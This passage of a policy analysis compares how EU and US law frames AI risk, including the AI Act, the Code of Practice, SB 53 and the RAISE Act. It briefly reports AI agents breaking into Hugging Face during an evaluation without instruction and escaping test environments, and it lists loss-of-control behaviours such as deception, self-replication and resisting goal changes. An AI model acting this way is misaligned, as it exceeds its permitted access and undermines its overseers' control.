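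The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is a more practical attempt. It groups the risks of general-purpose AI by whether they arise from malicious use, malfunctions, or effects on society as a whole. Malicious use includes fraud and sexual deepfakes as well as biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control, though the evidence for them differs greatly. Users get unreliable answers every day, while experts disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is. This grouping lets readers compare dangers without first taking a side. But the report covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out two of the best-documented cases of harm, COMPAS and the Dutch tax authority's risk model.

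## How European Union law and politics describe AI risk

In its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission sorted AI by intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as "social scoring", in which a public authority rates citizens by their behaviour and then treats some worse in unrelated matters. It also wanted to ban live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. The next category, high-risk systems, included AI in eight listed areas, among them education, hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts. The Commission proposed little more than a labelling requirement for chatbots and deepfakes, and almost no requirements for other AI.

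Under the Act, a company that sells high-risk software must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and let a person supervise the system in use. That person must be able to disregard its output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act included human control from the start, but only as one employee's control over one product, and it made no provision for a system that might try to bypass the stop button.

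The final Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Bostrom multiplies these two quantities to argue for paying attention to extinction, whereas European legislators listed situations in which people depend on somebody else's decision and can seldom contest it. This part of the Act applies the present-harm framing through product law. A model like the one the Dutch tax authority used would probably be high-risk, because the list covers software that public bodies use to decide whether to grant or reclaim essential benefits.

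### How "systemic risk" entered the Act

Campaigners pointed out in 2021 that a law that regulates AI according to its use has trouble covering models with no particular use. National governments were already drafting rules for general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its release made the problem urgent. The European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final version that December.

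Article 3(65) of the Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build on a model.

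This definition could cover both framings. A model that escapes its developer's control could qualify, and so could a biased model used in hundreds of products. The first condition makes it harder for discrimination to qualify, though. COMPAS and the Dutch risk model were simple programs by today's standards, and a developer's lawyer could argue that a harm that simple programs also cause is not specific to the most advanced models. The opposing lawyer could reply that only a very capable model can spread one bias to so many products at once.

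To help officials tell which models count, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train it. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) by the number of text fragments it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would fall just under the threshold if trained on 15 trillion fragments (9 × 10²⁴ operations) and just over it if trained on 20 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁵). A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

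A developer whose model crosses the training compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate smaller models, for instance because many businesses depend on them. Training compute is at best a proxy for danger. Legislators anticipated part of the difficulty with the threshold and told the Commission to adjust it as algorithms and chips improve. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, considered the threshold too high and objected that the Act excludes systems designed only for military purposes.

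Article 55 requires the makers of these models to test them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

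The existential-risk framing appears most clearly in Recital 110 of the AI Act. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they impose no duties. Drawing on risks that "international approaches" had identified, legislators listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, help with weapons of mass destruction, and offensive hacking. The same sentence lists harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. The recital does not mention extinction, and the largest concrete disaster it describes is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community.

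### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves developers to work out what to test for, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice with the details. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the working groups. The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, lists four risks that every signatory must examine.

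The first risk is that a model helps somebody cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. The second is that it enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks. The third is "harmful manipulation", the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control. The experts listed possible sources of it, including a model deceiving people, replicating itself, pursuing power and resisting changes to its goals. Compliance officers in Europe now have to look for these behaviours, which are close to those Bostrom and Yudkowsky had predicted for a sufficiently capable machine.

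For each risk, the company considers how the harm might happen, tests the model, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. It may go ahead with developing or selling the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. This is a conditional halt, a milder version of the remedy called for by people who frame AI as an existential risk. But the company sets the limits and makes the first judgement, while the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, reviews its work.

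The Code is less strict about risks to fundamental rights. Signatories must treat the four named risks as systemic. They must also consider other risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and intimate images made without consent. But each company decides whether such a risk is systemic for its own model.

This ranking was controversial before the Code was finished. In March 2025, current and former European lawmakers wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, objecting that a draft had made tests for discrimination and disinformation voluntary. They feared that developers with "more extreme political positions" could distort European elections and restrict freedom of information, according to the letter published by Fortune (2025). The first signatory was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead Parliament's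 negotiations on the Act. After the Code was published, he and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, called it a compromise and a necessary first layer of protection, but worried about how it would work in practice (Agence Europe, *AI Code of Practice*).

There is a reasonable case for the four risks, because they depend on what the newest models can do and the high-risk rules already address discrimination when an employer or public body uses a system. The lawmakers' complaint is strongest where those rules don't apply, since a flaw in a general model can also reach people through products that are not on the high-risk list.

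Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties, but following it does not create a presumption that they comply, as European Union legislators stressed in their 2026 amendment. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must show that they comply in another way.

### The delays of 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules that were supposed to catch discrimination. It did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that also banned "nudification" systems. Attitudes in Brussels had already changed by February 2025, when the Commission had just shelved a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, Mügge and Saari (2025) described fatigue with regulation even among people who supported strong rules, and noted that Virkkunen wanted the codes mostly to "help and support" companies.

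| Rule | Start date set in 2024 | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | August 2026 | December 2027 |
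| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

European Union legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. They said that the technical standards for complying with the law were late, that the national authorities meant to supervise companies were also late, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs. They did not argue that discrimination had become less important. They widened the permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but added no duty to look for it.

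The delay may last longer for some products than the table shows. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment program launched just before the deadline could keep its old design for years. Data-protection and equality law would still apply to it, but the AI Act's specific checks would not.

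Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the amendment. EDRi had campaigned against any delay. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argued that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems. It called the changes more cosmetic than real because the EU had mainly given itself more time. On that view, the argument about the same duties will return before December 2027.

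Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from them, evaluate their models, order changes or a withdrawal from the market, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 31 July it presented a new enforcement team, which Fortune (2026) expected to look for violations involving sexually explicit material, faked photos and videos, and cyber threats to public infrastructure. The Commission had sent its first requests for information by September, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, which cited Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier. He also said that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the leading models and was testing them.

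The law initially focused on how employers, police forces and benefit offices use AI, but its detailed duties are being enforced first against the makers of the most capable models. Enforcement against both groups was originally due to start on the same day. The delay for the first group is due in large part to late paperwork, so it is weak evidence that European officials now fear loss of control more than discrimination. Whatever its cause, the delay still affects people whom hiring programs turn down in 2027.

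### Warnings of extinction in Brussels

On 13 September 2023, before the AI Act was finished, von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She said that AI was advancing faster than even its developers had expected, and proposed an international panel of experts like the one that advises governments on climate change. She also promised European start-ups access to supercomputers.

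In this speech, one of her most visible of the year, the EU's most senior official endorsed the warning about extinction, which shows that Americans are not the only people who talk about that risk. But she adopted only the statement's description of the problem. Her remedies were guardrails, international governance and support for innovation, none of which would have required a laboratory to stop its work.

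In June 2026, when a new generation of models raised concerns about hacking, the European Commission held that existing EU laws on cybersecurity and AI could help manage the risks (Euronews, 2026). The Commission also saw the episode as further evidence that Europe needed its own technology.

Officials gave a similar answer to a much more alarming message that September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews. He claimed that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Pieter Haeck of Politico gathered reactions in Brussels, and the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed his report. McNamara replied that the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario with the AI Act. Benifei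 wanted Europe to enforce the Act's duties in full, and Regnier said the EU already had a legal framework for the risks of advanced models. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, called Coxon's post ridiculous but also saw it as a huge opportunity for von der Leyen to explain why the Act exists.

The officials were right about the text. The Code lists loss of control as a risk, and the recital on alignment predates Coxon's warning by more than two years. It is much less certain whether the Act would prevent what Coxon fears. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risk, but nobody yet has a proven method for keeping a system more capable than its makers under control.

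It is also unclear when the Act begins to apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Yet under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, where a dangerous ability may appear before any customer has the model. In such a case, a company could rely on the exemption, and the AI Office could cite the recital and Article 55 in response. Unlike the articles, the recital is not binding, so the office would have the harder argument on any point that Article 55 leaves open.

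Enforcement also depends on scarce expertise. According to Digi24, the AI Office has hired outside researchers to help with supervision, including METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR may well be the right choice for both jobs, but a regulator that uses the same few specialists as the companies will find it harder to form an independent view. This reliance on METR also shows how much the European approach to loss of control draws on Californian research.

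### Von der Leyen's speech of September 2026

Von der Leyen spoke to Parliament again on 16 September 2026, four days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. She endorsed his call and adopted his vocabulary. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) quotes her warning that new models would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She also warned of self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves. She cited agents that had escaped from their test environments or inserted malicious code as early signs of this danger.

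She again relied on the people who sell the technology. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her as saying that the heads of the most advanced companies "tell us that it is time to slow down". Scientists had criticised her in 2025 for repeating forecasts by several chief executives. That objection is weaker here, because these executives were asking for restraint on their own products and she could also point to the Hugging Face incident. It still has some force, since leading companies may have their own reasons to want everyone to slow down.

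In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its summary of the speech, the European Commission promises to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's existing efforts. It also plans to work with partners on testing models and on early warning, and von der Leyen named Canada and Britain as partners. She called the AI Act crucial. The Act allows the Commission to give companies orders, but the Commission is inviting the laboratories to cooperate. Regnier sounded firmer when reporters asked him about slowing AI down. He said that the EU welcomed new models if they complied with its law, and that companies were obliged to comply.

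In the same speech von der Leyen urged Europeans to use more AI in factories, hospitals, farming, energy grids and defence, and promised initiatives for industry in November. She linked this ambition to her warnings by saying, "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities". This makes safety a condition for economic benefit, and the aims of the AI Act also pair the two. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, noticed a change in her industrial argument. In 2025 she had described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence, but now she said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to benefit most from it. A leader who accepts that others will build the most advanced models can ask for a slowdown with less harm to her own industry.

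In the opening pages of her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) also raises more familiar worries about the effects of rapid technological change on jobs, livelihoods and democracy. She does not treat self-improving machines and the worries of working families as competing subjects.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

The heads of the 27 national governments held their first summit discussion of AI on 13 November 2026, at an informal meeting in Dublin. Hinton, one of two invited guests, warned that AI might outgrow people's ability to control it. He puts the risk that it will wipe out humanity over the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Like Ord's one in ten, this is a personal judgement. The other guest was Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French company that develops its own general-purpose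 models. He told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, money and coordination, as Boursorama (2026) reported from the news agency AFP.

A European official told Politico that the conversation swung between the threat to humanity's existence and the benefits to the economy. The Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were much more important things, referring to the choice of a European representative for peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Politico presented such remarks as signs of paralysis and resignation. But Latvia borders Russia, so Kulbergs could take Hinton's warning seriously and still consider the war more urgent.

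Officials had prepared a note for the meeting that mostly described present or near-term dangers. According to the Greek outlet Infocom (2026), these included disinformation and foreign interference in elections, loss of privacy, discrimination, and cyberattacks on essential services. The note also covered Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services and advanced models. The leaders discussed the concentration of market power, international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, and fundamental rights, including those of children.

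Dependence on foreign technology fits neither of the two framings well, yet some Europeans describe it in apocalyptic terms. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, reported on a story by European AI researchers set in 2031. In it, an American vice-president demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines, and threatens to cut off Europe's computing power if refused. The AI systems in the story obey their owners, and the danger arises because those owners are abroad. In a small real example of such dependence, a failure of Microsoft's services disrupted EU institutions during the Dublin meeting.

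The most definite proposals concerned investment. Von der Leyen said that technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion and promised a financing plan for the leaders' next summit in late November. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged Europe to decide faster and give its own companies their first large contracts. On safety, Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents, which governments could use whether a criminal or a runaway agent was the cause. Both countries also argued for more use of AI. Finland already leads in the figures that The Brussels Times reported from von der Leyen, with 66 per cent of its businesses using AI in 2025, against 37 per cent across the EU.

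Nobody had expected major decisions in Dublin. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium. A separate EU social summit later that year will discuss AI's effects on work.

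## How American federal and state policy describes AI risk

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the AI Act. Most federal statements about AI risk come in executive orders and plans. These mainly direct federal agencies, and a new president can revoke them. Starting in 2022, the White House described AI in terms of civil rights, and it later added dangerous capabilities. Since 2025 it has described AI mostly in terms of competition with China. Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws.

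### From civil rights to global dominance

President Biden's White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The *Blueprint* objects to technology used "in ways that threaten the rights of the American public". It cites hiring and credit software that reproduced old inequities, and tells readers, "You should not face discrimination by algorithms". It also says people should know when an automated system is judging them, get an explanation of the result, and be able to reach a person who can correct mistakes.

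The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It sets no capability threshold, on the grounds that unsophisticated tools can also do this kind of damage. Its examples include education, employment, credit and government benefits, all of which the AI Act also lists as high-risk areas. The Blueprint closely resembles European thinking, but it was only advice, with no fines for companies that ignored it.

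A year later, Biden combined this language with warnings about dangerous capabilities. His executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, condemns AI that has deepened discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare". It also introduces the "dual-use foundation model", a large general model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting weaknesses for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

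President Biden's executive order referred to loss of control months before the EU adopted its recital on alignment. Biden relied mainly on agencies applying existing civil-rights and consumer law to address discrimination, but he required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government of training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

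Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which commits the country "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It presents regulation left over from Biden as the main problem, and the only fault it finds in AI systems themselves is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's officials had used "bias" to mean unfair treatment of people who were already disadvantaged, but Trump used it to mean political opinions that developers build into their products.

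The January order does not mention China, but Trump's officials named it as the rival in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. They described "a race to achieve global dominance" and complained that American energy capacity had stagnated while China quickly built out its grid. The plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprints with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), compares the contest to the space race. AGORA, a database of AI policy, has the full text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Officials proposed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, tighten controls on chip exports and check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. They also wanted to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidelines on managing AI risk.

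America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national-security risks through cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it calls for the government to test for these risks. It acknowledges that the inner workings of these systems "are poorly understood" and recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. It also recommends that laboratories with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Many people worried about extreme risks had asked for measures like these.

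The plan justifies the tests partly on the grounds that American models are ahead, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. A hiring program that turns down black applicants doesn't show what adversaries will soon have, so an official who thinks mainly about adversaries has little reason to examine it. The 2025 documents cut discrimination from the federal account of AI risk much more thoroughly than they cut weapons.

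Federal policy still addressed some present harms. Trump's budget office kept rules similar to Biden's that make federal agencies manage the risks of their own "high-impact" AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Websites have to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. Senators from both parties sponsored the law, and the First Lady supported it.

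### The institute that lost "safety" from its name

Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The institute's purpose, as quoted by the German Marshall Fund, was to "define and advance the science of AI safety". In March 2025, a month after Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. These terms came from the vocabularies of both research communities.

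The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

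Much of the institute's work continued after it was renamed, since testing models for dangerous capabilities had been central to it. The department does not list loss of control among its examples, although "such as" allows for risks it does not name. The word "demonstrable" may matter more, because it favours dangers that testers can already show in a laboratory over those that researchers infer from how future systems might behave.

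CAISI also has duties that concern economic and political competition. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign systems. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a description that Trump's officials could easily apply to the AI Act.

### Extreme risks in Congress

Congress has debated AI far more than it has legislated on it. In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a framework for "extreme" AI risks. They were concerned that AI could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks. The framework would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required developers to get a licence before releasing them.

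That December they and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill on the same subject, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which did not pass. The sponsors seem to have chosen the title because they expected colleagues to be more receptive to warnings of catastrophe if these were presented as part of a contest with other countries.

The senators' four risks all involve people who misuse a model. A bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025 also addresses loss of control. It would require developers to submit advanced models to federal testing for that and other risks. That month Hawley chaired a hearing at which bereaved parents testified about chatbots that, they said, had encouraged their children to kill themselves. A year later he opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.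 Hawley presents AI both as a danger to children and as a technology that could escape human control, and he blames the companies for both.

Local politicians have also taken up extreme risks. In October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI, with testimony from people at AI laboratories and people who had recently left them.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

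California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier models. It was milder than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

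The law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than one billion dollars in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

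- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires a catastrophe to meet criteria for both the scale of the harm and the kind of conduct involved. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these criteria side by side, as if any one of them were enough. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides over a year, more than 50 people would be dead, but the episode would not count as a catastrophe under the law because the deaths did not occur in a single incident and encouraging suicide is not on the list of conduct.

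The three kinds of conduct closely match the examples in Biden's order, and the law applies to models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Californian legislators thus preserved the part of the order that dealt with dangerous capabilities after Trump had revoked the whole order. But the law counts events far smaller than human extinction as catastrophes. An accident that seriously injured 51 people would be large enough if the model's conduct was one of the three kinds. The law can win support both from people who fear for humanity's survival, because it makes companies look for early signs of that danger, and from legislators who find extinction far-fetched but want protection against a disaster on the scale of a plane crash.

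New York passed almost the same law as California after a similar debate. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The amended version became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators replaced their definition of serious harm with California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The act originally identified large developers by their spending on computing, at least $5 million on one model and $100 million in all, but now uses California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue.

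They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the statement of purpose of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

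The German Marshall Fund counts seven other states that have introduced similar bills. Democrats proposed four of the nine bills it tallied, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. Utah's bill is modelled on laws about catastrophe, but it would also address a present harm by requiring developers to publish plans for protecting children.

### A hiring program and a cyberattack

A hypothetical case shows what California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A recruitment program marks down women, and employers who use it reject 20,000 women they would otherwise have hired at $60,000 a year, which adds up to $1.2 billion a year in lost pay. SB 53 does not treat this as a catastrophic risk, even though the sum exceeds a billion dollars, because the rejections are thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident, lost pay is hard to describe as damage to property,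 and discrimination is not on the definition's list of conduct. The program was probably also trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model, but the harm would fall outside the definition even if a company had built the program on top of a frontier model.

The AI Act classifies the program as a high-risk system because hiring is one of the Act's listed areas. Its maker has to examine the training data for bias and make sure a person can disregard the program's ratings. In July 2026, EU legislators agreed to delay the start of these duties to December 2027.

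In the second case, a frontier model is used in a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion worth of equipment at power stations. The cyberattack clause in SB 53 covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the attack, chooses the targets and asks the model to write each piece of code, the clause does not apply, however great the damage. It would apply if the criminal instead gave an AI agent a general goal and the agent found the targets and broke in by itself.

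The EU's rules give this distinction less weight. Under the Code of Practice, developers have to consider whether a model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, which a model can do with or without a person directing it. The EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

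| Case | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Category in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment program marks down women | No, whatever the total loss | High-risk system, with duties from December 2027 |
| A criminal directs a $2 billion cyberattack with a frontier model's help | Not under the cyberattack clause | Systemic risk |
| A frontier model carries out the same attack without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Systemic risk |

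The middle row matters less in practice than it seems to, because SB 53 is about foreseeable risks, and a model that can help an expert break into a power station may soon be able to do it alone. A careful developer would test for both. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being told to, resembles two kinds of conduct on California's list. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, but the incident makes it harder for a developer to claim that a larger, similar attack is unforeseeable.

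California addresses both catastrophic AI risks and hiring discrimination against women, but in different legal texts. SB 53 is a narrow law about catastrophic risks, whereas the EU's AI Act tries to cover most of the field. Since October 2025, separate rules have applied California's law against employment discrimination to automated hiring tools. A reader who looked only at SB 53 would get a distorted picture of what the state's legislators and officials worry about.

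### Discrimination, work and children

In most American states, AI law addresses present harms. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, treats the RAISE Act as an exception because most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

New York City requires a bias audit before a company uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The employer must publish these figures, but the city sets no minimum ratio, so the rule works mainly by exposing employers to bad publicity and possible lawsuits.

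Illinois has banned employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination, even if it is unintended. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing and loans. Its legislators then postponed the law's start date, as the EU later did with its rules for high-risk AI.

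Other laws protect people from what AI systems say or do to them. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, to take precautions, and to take more when they know a user is a child. Illinois and Utah have banned or restricted AI therapists. North Dakota has extended its harassment law to cover stalking with a robot.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined what state officials wrote before many of these laws existed. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these published a report between 2020 and 2025. They recorded every risk the reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 works, mostly research, that classify AI risks.

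| Risk | Share of research works that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The last row is striking because a single sentence in any of the 18 reports would have changed it. One of those reports is California's, yet two years after writing it the state passed a law on models that evade their developers' control. The figures may overstate the contrast with research, since Migineishvili and colleagues chose works meant to list risks, while several committees mainly wanted to know how their own agencies could use AI. The reports also predate the alarms of 2026. They are still good evidence that officials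 in many states, when asked to think about AI, thought first of unfairness and faulty information, much as European officials did.

The state reports treated harm as something a faulty tool does to individuals. Committees typically responded to biased software by recommending a risk assessment of the model. They seldom asked what to do if the bias came from decades of unequal policing or housing, or whether an agency should use the software at all. Migineishvili and colleagues connect this with who was consulted. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside contributors, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Most reports also described AI as inevitable and discussed its benefits in more depth than its risks. They covered the same subject as campaigners such as Timnit Gebru, but did not make the campaigners' argument that people have a right to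 refuse a harmful system.

### Washington against the state laws

The federal government has tried to limit both kinds of state law through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Trump's allies in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise but abandoned it over present harms, fearing that it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and musicians.

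In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order that seeks a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and creates a task force to sue states whose laws conflict with federal policy. According to the German Marshall Fund, the task force can object to state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". The order singles out Colorado's discrimination law as an example of a rule that might force models to give false answers. The task force can also argue that laws compelling companies to disclose information violate their freedom of speech, which threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they consist largely of disclosure requirements. The only type of harm for which the order explicitly exempts state laws is harm to children.

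Many legal experts doubt that the order can achieve much by itself, because the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to preempt state law. The order may still discourage states from passing new laws, since defending one in court is expensive. But Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

By the summer of 2026, Trump's officials were working on their own safety rules. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, the administration at first opposed regulation but, as models quickly became more powerful, began deciding which ones needed oversight. Under another of Trump's executive orders, it was due to publish a voluntary framework by 1 August. Axios contrasts Europe's reliance on several independent checks with American reliance on standards written by companies or the government.

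Trump himself did not describe AI as dangerous. He answered Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet a day earlier his administration, whose officials describe AI as a race, had announced a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents, along with regular talks on "super intelligence".

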